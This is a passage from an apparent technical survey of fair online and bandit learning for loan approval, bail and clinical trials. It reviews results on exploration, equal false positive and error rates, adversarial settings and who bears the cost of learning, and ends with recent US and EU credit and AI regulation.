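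With a tolerance of 5 points, the test would keep any policy whose measured gap is at most 17 points. Rule A has a gap of 15 points, so it would pass about four times in five. It also makes the fewest errors, so the adaptive phase would then move towards it, and the lender would end up with the policy that the constraint was meant to exclude.

After 34,500 opening rounds, the same calculation gives an allowance of about 4 points, and Rule A would fail the test. The added gap could still be 8 points, rather than the 2 points that the formula gives with a constant of 1. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 570,000 rounds, more than half of the horizon. Even with a constant of 1, a lender that wants 2 points of slack and regret of order √T needs a horizon of about two billion applicants.

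The constants in the proof are larger still. They set the smallest chance μ in round t at 3.2 ln(|H|²T³/δ)/√t. Every decision would be a coin toss for roughly the first 160,000 rounds, and 40% would still be coin tosses in the millionth round, when μ is about 0.2. The proof's bound on extra error per round is uninformative until it drops below 1, which takes about five billion applicants. The proof also requires the solver to work to a precision of 1/T, for which the guarantee allows on the order of T² runs of the training program each time, or a trillion when T is a million. That is polynomial, but no lender could do it. Nobody would use these constants in practice, but the proof does not cover a version with smaller ones.

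Regret also does not include the permanent loss from the constraint. The best policy with a 5-point gap makes two more errors per 100 applicants than Rule A, or 20,000 more over a million applicants, which exceeds the 15,000 in the first row of the table.

### Spreading the exploration out

Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, argue that a bank is unlikely to take huge losses in certain years to gather information. Their algorithm instead explores a little in every period and caps the false discovery rate, the share of approved applicants who default.

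Suppose defaults are capped at 15% of approvals. Among kinds of applicants with enough past outcomes, the bank approves 1,000 people using a classifier it trusts to keep defaults to at most 7.5%. It can then also approve 88 applicants of less familiar kinds. Even if all 88 defaulted, there would be at most 163 defaults among 1,088 approvals, just under 15%. Over time, the unfamiliar kinds become familiar. To avoid overlooking a group, the bank can choose the 88 so that each group's share of them matches its share of the unfamiliar applicants.

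Keswani and colleagues tested this on income data for about 251,000 Californians, split into 40 periods, with a loss of 500 for each bad approval and a gain of 200 for each good one. With fairness rules in both parts of the algorithm, revenue averaged 74,100 per period and the gap in true positive rates between black and white applicants averaged 6 points. A classifier trained on a fully labelled random sample averaged 75,700 with a 12-point gap, and one that retrained without exploring averaged 71,100 with an 11-point gap. The standard errors on the algorithm's revenue are around 12,000, so these differences in revenue mean little. Three earlier exploration methods earned much less, and two of them lost money.

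The cap doesn't replace the constraint, because the algorithm doesn't limit the gap in false positive rates in any round. The bank also needs a starting classifier that already meets the cap. Keswani and colleagues did not run the algorithm of Bechavod and colleagues, so there is no direct comparison.

### A paper without experiments

Bechavod and colleagues did not run their algorithm either. One NeurIPS 2019 reviewer called the paper "a work in progress" for this reason, and also said it lacked a conclusion and a comparison with a baseline. Another did not consider the lack of experiments a "show-stopping flaw" and argued for acceptance.

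Bechavod and colleagues replied that they had asked a theoretical question, whether an algorithm can satisfy a statistical fairness rule in every round and still have regret of order √T, and that experiments could not answer it. They said nobody had studied the problem before, so there was no rival method to test against. They also pointed out that their algorithm combines two existing ones known to run efficiently, and said their modifications would not affect the running time. They offered to describe the approve-then-commit method as a baseline, and the published version does so.

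Simulations could have answered practical questions, such as how much slack 3,700 labels give in practice and whether a policy like Rule A passes the test, although no experiment can establish a growth rate and the lower bound doesn't need one. The claim about running time is also weaker than it looks. *Taming the Monster* calls its solver only a few hundred times over a million rounds, and did well in its own small experiment. But each of those calls is a single run of a training program, whereas each call to the fair solver is a whole pricing game. Solving that game to a rough precision may be fast enough, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

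### Choosing among ready-made classifiers

Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, study an easier problem and test their method extensively. An organisation already has several classifiers, which may be trained models, large language models or people, and wants to find the best one while using them on real cases. Each case goes to one classifier. The value of a classifier is

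accuracy − λ × fairness gap − cost of using it,

where λ is the weight the organisation puts on fairness.

The method is Thompson sampling, which chooses a classifier by drawing at random from the plausible range of each one's performance. If a classifier has been right on 80 of 100 cases, its true accuracy is probably between 72% and 88%. For each classifier, the method draws one plausible figure for accuracy and one for the share of positive decisions in each group, then calculates the classifier's value from these figures. The classifier with the highest value gets the case. One that has had few cases has a wide range of plausible figures, so it sometimes has the highest value and gets tried again.

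Kher and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with five alternatives on seven data sets. Four of these cover bank marketing, credit default and income (two sets), each with 18 trained classifiers. In two others, 56 language models judge whether comments are toxic and 16 guess people's occupations from their biographies. In the last, ten groups of human workers label hate speech. Each run had 50,000 cases, and results were averaged over 10,000 runs. They measured regret on each data set twice, first counting only accuracy and then only fairness. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret in 12 of the 14 comparisons and was close to the best in the other two. On the credit data, counting only fairness, the classifiers it chose had a gap that averaged 0.18 points above the smallest available, compared with 0.65 points for the next best method. On four of the data sets, it also had the lowest regret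 at every value of λ they tried.

With 10,000 cases or fewer, Thompson sampling often did worse than a simpler method that picks a classifier at random 10% of the time and otherwise uses the current best. With only three classifiers, all close to the best trade-off, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret at 14% of the values of λ on the bank data and 21% on the credit data. Small groups also slow its learning. The fairness part of the regret bound grows with λ/√π, where π is the smaller group's share of the cases, so it is 3.5 times as large when that group has 4% of the cases as when the groups are equal in size.

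The method doesn't guarantee equal false positive rates or a limit on the gap in any given round. It can favor a classifier with a large gap if that classifier is accurate enough, and it has to use unfair classifiers before it can detect that they are unfair. The tests measured fairness by demographic parity. Kher and colleagues explain how to use error rates instead, but the method would then have to wait for the labels. It assumes that every label eventually arrives, but a lender never gets labels for the people it refuses.

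It also looks for the best single classifier. With Rules A and B, it would settle on A if λ is below 0.4 and on B if λ is between 0.4 and 1.2. But the mixture of ¼ A and ¾ B has a gap of zero and an accuracy of 77%, so its value is higher than either rule's for any λ above 0.2. Regret measured against the best single classifier doesn't include that difference in value.

The guarantees of Kher and colleagues and of Bechavod and colleagues both depend on every case coming from the same distribution. A fairness test based on the first 3,700 applicants is of little use if later applicants are different.

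## When the data follow no fixed distribution

The guarantees so far assume that applicants are drawn from a fixed distribution, but the economy changes, and one loan can affect whether the next is repaid. The lender's decisions may also change who applies, since a reputation for approving loans can attract different people.

Adversarial online learning does not assume a fixed distribution. An opponent chooses each applicant's label and may choose it to make the learner perform as badly as possible. This is a worst-case assumption. A guarantee that holds against such an opponent holds for any sequence of events, so the lender doesn't have to guess how the world will change. Regret is now the learner's errors minus those of the single predictor that did best on the sequence that occurred.

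Blum and colleagues study fairness in this setting under assumptions that otherwise make the lender's task easy. The lender sees every true label, including those of people it refuses. The error rates only have to match on average by the end of the run. Every predictor on the lender's list is also "fair in isolation", meaning that on any sequence it has the same error rates in both groups. If applicants came from one distribution, the lender would soon find the best predictor and follow it, so its error rates would be equal too. Without a fixed distribution, a lender can combine fair predictors, keep its regret low and still end up with unequal error rates.

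### Two phases

The first construction has two groups of equal size and two predictors. One predictor rejects every applicant, and the other makes a mistake a quarter of the time, whatever the applicant's group or label. The run has two halves, and the table shows a long run scaled down to 800 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: would repay, would default | 100, 100 | 0, 200 |
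| Phase 2: would repay, would default | 100, 100 | 200, 0 |
| Repayers refused in phase 1 | 100 of 100 | none applied |
| Repayers refused in phase 2 | 25 of 100 | 50 of 200 |
| False negative rate over the run | 62.5% | 25% |

Over the whole run, each group has 200 people who would repay and 200 who would default. Only the order differs.

In phase 1, a quarter of applicants would repay, so refusing everyone is wrong a quarter of the time. The opponent sets the other predictor's error rate slightly higher, so a learner with low regret has to refuse nearly everyone. If it relied on the second predictor instead, the opponent would make everyone default in phase 2, and the predictor that refuses everyone would make fewer errors than the learner by a margin proportional to the length of the run. In the actual phase 2, three-quarters of applicants would repay, so refusing everyone is wrong three-quarters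 of the time, and the learner switches to the second predictor.

Blum and colleagues prove that this happens to any learner that ignores group membership and has vanishing regret. The opponent can make the gap arbitrarily close to 3/8.

This learner's policy is fair in every round. Within a round it mixes the two predictors in the same proportions for everybody, and each predictor treats the two groups' repayers alike, so the gap in that round is zero. The learner is still unfair on average, because the weights on the predictors shift over time and the two groups' repayers arrive at different times. Under a fixed distribution, each group's repayers would be spread evenly over the run, so the shift would affect both groups equally. The lender described earlier, which alternated between favouring men and favouring women, was instead unfair every day but fair on average.

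I don't think it is quite right to describe group A's repayers in phase 1 as merely unlucky in their timing.

The lender refused group A's applicants mainly because of group B's defaults. For group A, refusing everyone was wrong half the time, while the other predictor was wrong only a quarter of the time.

### The same gap in false positive rates

Blum and colleagues state the result for false negative rates, but swapping the labels gives the same result for false positive rates. The first predictor now approves everyone instead of refusing everyone, and phase 1 is a boom in which all of group B and half of group A would repay. The lender approves everyone, since this is wrong only a quarter of the time. In the slump that follows, all of group B and half of group A would default, so the lender switches to the other predictor.

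In group A, all 100 would-be defaulters who apply in the boom get loans, and so do 25 of the 100 who apply in the slump. The group's false positive rate is therefore 62.5%. Group B's 200 would-be defaulters all apply in the slump, and 50 of them get loans, for a false positive rate of 25%.

### Learners that use the group

A second theorem shows that letting the learner treat the groups differently does not solve the problem whenever one group makes up less than 49% of arrivals. The predictors are even simpler, since one approves everyone and the other refuses everyone.

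Suppose group A is a quarter of arrivals. Phase 1 lasts for about 1% of the run, and everyone in group B would default. For each applicant from group A, the opponent looks at how likely the learner is to refuse. The applicant would default if that chance is below about 99% and repay if it is higher. Group A's repayers therefore arrive only when the learner is almost certain to refuse them, so their false negative rate is about 99%.

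The learner could avoid this by always keeping its chance of approval above 1%. But then the opponent could let everyone default, both in phase 1 and for the rest of the run. The predictor that refuses everyone would make no mistakes, and the learner's approvals in phase 1 would add up to a regret proportional to T.

So the learner has to commit, and in phase 2 the opponent makes all of group B repay and all of group A default. Approving everyone is now wrong for only about a quarter of applicants. The proof uses just the fact that this is under half, which means that a learner with low regret can't be wrong on much more than half of the run. Group B is three-quarters of arrivals, so the learner can refuse at most about two-thirds of its repayers. The gap is at least 99 − 67 = 32 points. If group A's share of arrivals is b, the guaranteed gap is

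(0.49 − 0.99b) / (1 − b),

which is 43 points when b is 10% and about 1 point when it is 49%.

The argument fails when the groups are equal. Approving everyone in phase 2 is then wrong half the time, and so is refusing everyone, so the learner can be as harsh to group B as it was to group A without doing worse. Blum and colleagues leave open whether some learner can always keep the rates equal in balanced cases.

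The label swap works here too. In the false positive version, group A's would-be defaulters apply only when the lender is almost certain to approve them. The closest real case is probably fraud, where people look for a lender that is approving everyone.

The theorem describes very long runs. In a million rounds, phase 1 has about 9,900 applicants, and a 1% chance of approving each of them adds only about 99 errors. A learner with a regret of √T may make 1,000 extra errors, so it can hedge in this way. The errors from hedging reach √T at around a hundred million rounds. The first construction requires neither such long runs nor an opponent that reacts to the learner.

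### Equal error rates

Blum and colleagues do find a fairness rule, equal error rates, that can still be met when the data follow no fixed distribution. It requires the lender to make wrong decisions equally often in each group, counting mistaken approvals and refusals together.

The method is multiplicative weights, a standard online learning algorithm. Every predictor starts with a weight of 1. Each time a predictor is wrong, the algorithm multiplies that predictor's weight by 1 − η, where η is a small number such as 0.01. In each round, the algorithm picks one predictor to follow, with probability proportional to its weight. The lender runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each group, and the copies share no information.

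This works because multiplicative weights does about as well as the best predictor and no better. If there are d predictors and the best one makes L errors on a group, the algorithm's expected errors on that group lie between

(1 − 4η)L and (1 + η)L + (ln d)/η.

Suppose there are ten predictors, η = 0.01, each group has 100,000 applicants, and the best predictor is wrong 20% of the time. The algorithm's error rate is then between 19.2% and 20.4% in both groups, so the two rates differ by at most 1.2 percentage points. For a group of 10,000, the upper limit rises to 22.5%, because the last term of the bound doesn't shrink with the group.

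The lower limit is the unusual part. The two-phase example shows where it comes from.

| | False negative rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Error rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner for everyone | 62.5% and 25% | 12.5% and 0% | 37.5% and 12.5% |
| A separate copy for each group | 25% and 50% | 25% and 0% | 25% and 25% |

In phase 1, refusing everyone makes no errors on group B, while the other predictor makes 50 errors on the group's 200 applicants. In phase 2, refusing everyone is always wrong, but the algorithm keeps doing so until the 50-error lead is gone, which takes about 67 applicants. By then its error rate on group B is 25%, the same as on group A.

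The table also shows that equal error rates don't guarantee equal false negative or false positive rates. With separate copies, the false negative rates are still 25 points apart, now with group B worse off, and the false positive rates also differ by 25 points.

### Why cleverer learners fail

Both features of the method matter. Suppose the lender runs one copy for everybody, with two predictors. The run has four equal phases, and in each phase one predictor is always right and the other always wrong. The first predictor is right for group A, then the second for group B, then the second for group A, and finally the first for group B. Each predictor is wrong on half of each group, so both are fair in isolation. But the learner spends the second phase following the predictor that was right in the first, and the fourth following the one that was right in the third. Its predictions for group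 B are therefore out of date, and its error rate can end up close to 0% for group A and close to 100% for group B.

Separate copies of a better algorithm fail too. Some learners compete with the best *sequence* of predictors, allowing a few switches, and so adapt quickly when conditions change. In every round for group A, the opponent makes whichever predictor the learner favours wrong, so the learner's error rate is at least 50%. Each predictor then makes as many errors on group B as on group A, but in two long blocks. A learner that adapts quickly makes almost no mistakes on group B, so the two groups' error rates differ by about 50 percentage points. Multiplicative weights would have adapted slowly and made mistakes on about half of group B as well.

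This is a clear case of levelling down. The slower algorithm is fairer only because it does worse for group B, and it doesn't help group A. Blum and colleagues limit their recommendation to settings where all mistakes matter about equally, such as speech recognition. They also give an example where equal error rates would be an absurd test of fairness. If half the applicants in each of two groups are qualified, a racist admissions officer could admit everyone from one group and nobody from the other, and both groups would have an error rate of 50%.

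The assumption behind the positive result is also hard to meet. A reviewer of the paper by Blum and colleagues called it "a little strong" and did not find the positive results practically useful. Even a predictor that refuses everyone can violate the assumption. Its false positive rates are always equal across groups, but its error rate in each group is the share of people who would repay, so it is fair in isolation under the new rule only if the groups repay equally often.

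Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, replace equality between groups with a separate requirement for each group. Each group proposes a predictor, and the lender must do nearly as well on that group as the predictor would. They show that this is possible when groups overlap, and even when the lender sees labels only for people it approves. Each of their three methods for the latter case has a drawback, such as a running time that grows very rapidly with the number of groups.

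One classifier can't always do well for every group if the goal is a low average of each group's false positive and false negative rates. Suppose 90% of one group would repay a loan but only 10% of another would, and people who belong to both have an even chance of repaying. The first group has few defaulters, so each bad approval raises its average a lot, and refusing the people in both groups is better for it. The second has few repayers, so each wrong refusal raises its average a lot, and approving them is better.

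### Back to a fixed distribution

*Learning Fair Classifiers in Online Stochastic Settings* (Sun, Ramirez and colleagues, 2019) also uses weights, but assumes that applicants come from one distribution rather than being chosen by an opponent. The lender still sees every label, and the goal is approximately equalised odds. The algorithm keeps separate weights for each combination of group and true label. Since the lender doesn't know a new applicant's label, the algorithm picks one of the group's two sets of weights at random, adjusting the odds of that choice each round to balance the false positive gap, the false negative gap and regret.

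In the experiments, five standard models were trained on 70% of each data set, and the algorithm received the rest one person at a time. It was compared with running multiplicative weights separately for each group.

| Data set (rounds) | Method | False positive gap | False negative gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (24,421) | Separate weights by group | 5.2 points | 16.4 points | 19.5% |
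| | Sun and colleagues | 3.5 | 7.9 | 20.3% |
| German Credit (300) | Separate weights by group | 34.6 | 21.7 | 29.9% |
| | Sun and colleagues | 31.5 | 18.2 | 29.8% |
| COMPAS (1,584) | Separate weights by group | 13.9 | 24.9 | 33.5% |
| | Sun and colleagues | 12.4 | 21.0 | 34.7% |

The gaps shrink on every dataset, but the improvement is large only on the income data. On German Credit the differences are well within the spread between runs. One of the five models, a linear classifier, on its own had smaller gaps than the algorithm. On the income data its gaps were 2.2 and 2.6 points, with an error rate of 21.4%. On German Credit its gaps were zero and its error rate was 30%, about what approving everyone would give.

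Choosing the wrong set of weights adds errors, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge could amount to a small constant per round and make regret linear. Their fairness bound also assumes that every model is nearly fair to begin with, but some of the models on German Credit had false positive gaps of more than 40 percentage points.

### Which goals are compatible

In *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*, Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021) look for a general test of whether a learner can meet a goal and a fairness constraint at the same time. In their model, the applicants' forms and groups come from a fixed distribution that the learner doesn't know, while an opponent chooses the labels. The learner sees the form before deciding and finds out the group afterwards.

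The test comes from a 1956 theory by the statistician David Blackwell. Each round produces a list of numbers, for example one for regret and one for fairness, and the learner wants the running averages to end up in some target region. For a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, Blackwell's condition is that for every fixed way of choosing labels, a learner who knew it in advance could respond so that the averages end up in the region. If the condition holds, the learner can force the averages into the region even without that knowledge, and if it fails, the opponent choosing the labels can keep them out forever. Chzhen and colleagues prove that this still holds when the learner has to estimate the distribution of forms as it goes, even if the estimates improve very slowly.

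Suppose a lender must have low regret and keep its accuracy on the two groups within 5 points. The opponent makes everyone whose form is more typical of group A default, along with 55% of everyone else. To keep regret low, the lender must then refuse everybody, so it is always right about the first kind of form and right 55% of the time about the second. The distance between the groups' distributions of forms is the largest difference, over all sets of forms, between the shares of the two groups that fall in the set. The gap in accuracy between the groups is 45 points times this distance, so the lender can meet both requirements against this opponent only if the distance is at most 0.11. If 60% of one group and 45% of the other earn more than 30,000, the distance is at least 0.15, which is too large.

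Other pairs of requirements allow a compromise. Suppose the learner must give calibrated scores within each group and the same average score to both groups, and the labels depend on the group only through the form. The smallest possible calibration error and the gap in average scores then add up to the distance between the groups, apart from rounding. If that distance is 0.4, the learner can have perfect calibration and a gap of 0.4, no gap and a calibration error of 0.4, or anything in between.

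This test is harder to apply to equal false positive rates, because the region they define isn't convex. For example, the lender's policy has equal false positive rates in the boom and in the slump, but not on average over both, since the groups' would-be defaulters are split differently between the two phases. Chzhen and colleagues also assume that the learner sees its payoff in every round, and leave the lender's one-sided feedback to future work.

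### Results since 2024

Against an opponent, demographic parity is much easier to keep than equal false positive rates. Pasteris, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Fairness with Exponential Weights*, give an algorithm that satisfies demographic parity exactly in every round, with no assumption about how the people or the losses arise. Before each round, the learner has to know the population in which approval rates should match. It can then check any policy in advance, because approval rates, unlike false positive rates, don't depend on labels that the opponent hasn't chosen yet.

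The algorithm's regret against any policy with demographic parity grows at the same rate as that of an ordinary bandit algorithm run separately for each group with no fairness rule. With two groups, 100 kinds of form and a million applicants, the regret is about 17,000 errors, ignoring constants. When the population is unknown, the learner can estimate it from the people seen so far, but the parity is then only as accurate as that estimate.

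Work on general constraints has had to use a weaker benchmark for regret. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) cites a 2009 result that, when an adversary chooses the data, no learner can have vanishing regret against the best action that meets a constraint only on average. The usual substitute is the best action that meets the constraint in every round. Against this benchmark, the paper's method has regret of about √T over T rounds, and its total violation doesn't grow with T. The method drops an action the first time that action breaks the constraint, so a learner with 1,000 actions breaks it in at most 1,000 rounds.

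To use this method for false positive rates, a lender would have to treat a whole day's applicants as one round, since a single applicant isn't enough to measure a gap. As with the one-day monitoring windows, chance alone would eventually push almost any useful policy over a 5-point tolerance, and the method would drop it. A more lenient version drops an action only after its violations add up to a threshold, but its total violation may grow like √T. Both versions need every label at the end of the day, including those of refused applicants.

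## Who pays for the learning

All the guarantees so far, whether for a fixed distribution or against an opponent, bound total regret, which doesn't depend on who bears the errors or when they occur.

### What the total leaves out

Suppose the lender with Rules A and B and a tolerance of 5 points approves its first 3,700 applicants to collect labels. The best policy within the tolerance is an even mixture of the two rules.

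| First 3,700 applicants | Approve everyone | Best fair policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans that default | 1,110 | 259 | +851 |
| Repayers refused | 0 | 555 | −555 |
| All errors | 1,110 | 814 | +296 |

A regret of 296 is small over a million applicants, but it is 851 extra defaults minus 555 extra loans to people who could repay. With the values Keswani and colleagues use in their tests, a loss of 500 on a bad loan and a gain of 200 on a good one, the lender ends up 314,500 worse off. Keswani and colleagues also warn that a loan someone can't repay can damage that person's finances and credit score. In the theory, a default counts as one error even though it can hurt both the lender and the borrower.

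The total also doesn't reflect when people apply. Everyone who applies during the opening phase gets the loan. The best fair policy would refuse 21% of those who would repay, and only 23% of those who would default get a loan later. Early applicants who can repay therefore do better than those who come after them, while those who can't may do much worse.

### Approving everyone

The opening phase satisfies the constraint exactly, even though both groups have the highest possible false positive rate, because the constraint limits only the difference between the groups' rates.

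Equal false positive rates don't make the burden equal. Suppose a borrower gains 1 from a loan they repay and loses 3 from a loan they default on.

| | Group M | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 40% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 100% |
| Defaults among 1,850 applicants | 740 | 370 |
| Average value of the loan to an applicant | −0.6 | +0.2 |

With these values, the opening phase helps the average applicant from F and harms the average applicant from M, while the two groups' false positive rates stay equal throughout.

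The argument that the lender may do this anyway is fairly strong. The lender singles out no group, because only the date of application decides who falls into the opening phase. Everyone approved had asked for the loan. Later applicants gain a great deal, since a lender that never learned and went on approving everyone would make about 80,000 more errors than the best fair policy over the rest of the million. Refusing to explore also harms people. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) makes this point about medicine, where insisting on the best-looking treatment for every patient may slow learning and cause other unfairness through lack of information.

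According to the same paper, the main reasons for doubt are that some subgroups may bear more of the burden of exploration than others, as group M does here, and that exploring conflicts with a doctor's duty to give each patient the best available treatment. This conflict dates back to the origin of bandit problems, which, according to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), came out of the design of "ethical" medical trials meant to produce useful data while doing patients as little harm as possible.

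Patients in a trial normally agree to take part in it, whereas a borrower agrees only to a loan. Approval in the opening phase doesn't mean that the lender expects repayment, though a borrower may reasonably think it does. At the values above, a loan is worth taking only for someone with more than a 75% chance of repaying. People who know their own chances can turn the loan down, but people who rely on the lender's judgement can't protect themselves.

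The lender could tell applicants that it is approving everyone. Some would then decline, and the lender would learn false positive rates only for those who accepted, whose rates may differ from the population's. The theory offers little help with this problem because, as *Exploration and Incentivizing Participation in Randomized Trials* (2022) points out, bandit algorithms are generally not designed to make people willing to take part. The greedy algorithm is the notable exception, but it always picks the option that looks best and so never experiments on purpose.

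If a positive decision means release from prison, the opening phase releases everyone, which changes who is harmed. The prisoners benefit, including those a risk score would have needlessly kept inside. The harm falls on the victims of new offences. Regret and false positive rates don't include these victims, because both measure only decisions about prisoners. At the corrected rearrest rate in the COMPAS data, 36.2%, about 1,340 of 3,700 people would be rearrested within two years.

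ProPublica's two years of records cover about 6,150 black and white defendants. With that caseload, a court would finish the opening phase after about 14 months, then wait another two years for the last outcomes. Until they arrived, it would have to keep using constant rules (release everyone, hold everyone or draw lots) on about 6,000 more people.

For small loans, exploration looks defensible if the lender tells applicants what it is doing and takes the loss itself, for instance by writing off the debts of people it would not otherwise have approved. A court can't do the same, because the people at risk never applied for anything and it doesn't know who they are.

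### A limit on bad approvals

The cap that Keswani and colleagues put on bad approvals also determines how the burden of exploration is spread over time. In their tests, half of the 15% cap is reserved for exploration at first, and that reserve shrinks on a fixed schedule. For every 1,000 ordinary approvals, there are 88 exploratory ones in the first period, 37 in the tenth, 16 in the twentieth and none from the thirty-second on. Early applicants are still more likely than later ones to be approved for exploration, but the difference is much smaller than with an initial phase that approves everyone.

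Each kind of applicant (a combination of features and group) starts as unfamiliar. Its weight grows every period with its chance of being picked for exploration, and once the weight passes a threshold, the trained classifier makes the decisions for that kind. The bank can also favour unfamiliar applicants whom the classifier would approve. This reduces bad loans but can carry the classifier's bias into the exploration.

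Keswani and colleagues prove three guarantees, each with high probability:

- In every period, the share of bad approvals stays under the cap.
- Among familiar kinds of applicant, each new classifier does about as well for every group as any earlier one did.
- In the long run, every group gets results about as good as those of the best classifier that respects the cap.

The second guarantee is the most relevant to who bears the burden of learning, because under it no group gets a worse classifier so that another can get a better one. It requires a separate classifier for each group. All three guarantees require very large numbers of applicants. With 1,000 kinds of applicant, at least half of applicants approved, a 10-point margin of error and a 1% chance of failure, the proof requires about 12 billion applicants per period, while the test on income data had about 6,300.

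That test began with deliberately skewed records, in which the bank had approved 90% of the people who qualified and 10% of those who didn't. A bad loan costs 500 and a good one earns 200, so a bank loses money once more than 29% of its loans go bad. With one rival method, 35% of approved loans went bad, and the bank lost 14,700 per period. With another, an average of only 12% went bad, which was under the cap, but the bank still lost 17,200 per period. Keswani and colleagues attribute that loss to many bad approvals in the first periods, so a good average over the whole run can hide harm to the people who apply early.

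They also used German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, from which they drew 500 applicants per period. Their method, with fairness rules in both parts, earned 8,800 per period, and 11% of the loans it approved defaulted. A competing method with no cap earned 9,700, a difference well within the margin of error, but 24% of its loans defaulted. A bank that looked only at revenue would have little reason to prefer either method, even though borrowers defaulted more than twice as often under the one with no cap.

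The cap doesn't restrict how defaults are split between groups. Rule A would meet it easily, because 150 of its 1,300 approvals default, or 11.5%. But the share of approvals that default is 19% in group M and 4.5% in group F, and the groups' false positive rates are 15 points apart.

Exploration can also give two groups the same number of loans but reach a much larger share of the smaller group. In the income data, 7% of people are black. Suppose a bank makes 88 exploratory loans while every kind of applicant is still unfamiliar. If it splits them evenly between black and white applicants, one of the options Keswani and colleagues suggest, it learns about black applicants much faster. About 10% of black applicants would then get an exploratory loan, compared with 0.75% of white applicants. Black applicants who repay would gain credit that past lenders denied them, but the harm from loans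 that aren't repaid would fall disproportionately on black applicants.

A later paper, *Online Individualized Treatment Selection under Partial Feedback* (2026), applies the idea to medicine. Its method limits the expected share of mistaken selections among everyone treated, including people it treats in order to learn. A selection is a mistake if the patient does no better than a reference, such as an average outcome without the treatment. Many selections can be mistakes even when the average result is good. If three patients in ten gain 10 points and the other seven lose 1, the average gain is 2.3 points, but seven of the ten selections are mistakes.

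### Counting the worst-off rounds

Another response is to change the score, so that a bad start can't disappear into a good average. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, have clinical trials in mind, where each round is a patient. Write m_t for the expected reward in round t, before the learner makes any random choice. In place of the ordinary average they use

M = ((m₁^(−q) + … + m_T^(−q)) / T)^(−1/q),

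where a larger q puts more weight on the worst rounds. Regret is the expected reward of the best option minus M. Suppose 90 patients have an 80% chance of recovery and ten have a 10% chance.

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.73 |
| q = 1 | 0.47 |
| q = 2 | 0.30 |
| q = 5 | 0.16 |

As q grows, the score approaches 0.10, the figure for the worst-off patients. If any round has an expected reward of zero, the score is zero.

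With k options and an ordinary average, the best achievable regret per round (total regret divided by the number of rounds, T) is of order √(k/T). Sarkar and colleagues prove that this rate still holds for q up to 1, apart from logarithmic factors, and rises to √(k^q/T) for q above 1. With ten options and a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret per round rises from 0.003 with an ordinary average to 0.01 at q = 2 and 0.03 at q = 3. Getting back to 0.003 takes ten times as many rounds at q = 2 and a hundred times as many at q = 3.

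The proof uses k options, one of which is good while the others give zero reward on average, and the learner doesn't know which is which. At first, the learner picks the good option with probability 1/k, so a patient can expect only 1/k of the best reward. Raising that fraction to the power −q gives a penalty of k^q. With ten options and q = 2, the penalty for such a round is 100 times that for a round in which the learner has found the good option. The number of rounds needed to double the chance of picking it, from 1/k to 2/k, depends on how noisy the rewards are and hardly at all on k. The total penalty is therefore at least about k^q times that number for any algorithm.

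Earlier algorithms did worse than this by a factor of about √k because they tried every option equally often at the start. Sarkar and colleagues' algorithm puts the options in a random order and tries those near the front far more often. Once the data show that an option has a positive reward, the algorithm pairs each risky trial with a use of that safe option, and a coin toss decides which of the two patients gets which. In a simulation with 200 options, five of them much better than the rest, its expected reward rose in steps as it found better options. An earlier algorithm's expected reward stayed at about 25, compared with a best possible 1,000, until its exploration ended.

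This protects patients only before the random draw. A patient who draws the risky option is no better off for having had an even chance of the safe one. The score also averages over everyone who might arrive in a round. If the lender with Rules A and B had 10,000 applicants and approved the first 3,700, its accuracy would be 70% for those applicants and 78% for the rest. The ordinary average is 75.0%, and even at q = 5 the score is 74.4%. The two are close because, in each early round, the score combines a would-be defaulter who gets a harmful loan with a would-be repayer who gets a useful one.

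Sarkar and colleagues also assume that no option is harmful on average, which is reasonable for drugs that have already passed safety checks. But this assumption excludes the case that most needs protection, such as the loans to group M in the table above, which have an average value of −0.6 to the borrower.

### Rules that see the group

A learner that equalises false positive rates must know each person's group, at least when it measures the gap. Whether it should also use the group to decide is a separate question. The algorithm of Bechavod and colleagues may decide some applications by group alone, since its guarantee relies on the rules "approve only group F" and "approve only group M". At the 3% weight in the earlier example, with a million applicants, half of them men, "approve only group F" would refuse about 15,000 men because they are men.

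Ignoring the group can be worse for everybody. In the first of the two worlds used to prove the lower bound, any rule that treats the groups alike has an error rate of at least 25%, compared with 15% for the rule that uses the forms differently for each group. Keswani and colleagues say that a classifier may as well ignore the group if features and outcomes are distributed similarly across groups, but that using it may be appropriate if they differ. They add that their method protects only the groups that someone has defined.

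In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act broadly forbids discrimination in credit on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex and age, according to LexBlog. A lender could therefore hardly defend a rule that approves only women, even at a 3% weight. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule that removed the "effects test" from its regulation and said that the Act does not cover disparate impact, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. An unintended gap in error rates is therefore no longer a form of discrimination under the regulation. The rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which serve communities with poor access to credit. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate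 Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the rule took effect on 21 July, and courts may yet reject its reading of the Act. Two organisations challenged it in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, as happens when a lender retrains its model on its own approvals. This duty does not bind lenders yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amendment also extends the legal basis in EU data protection law for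 certain processing to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That helps a lender measure the gap between groups but does not permit it to decide applications by group.
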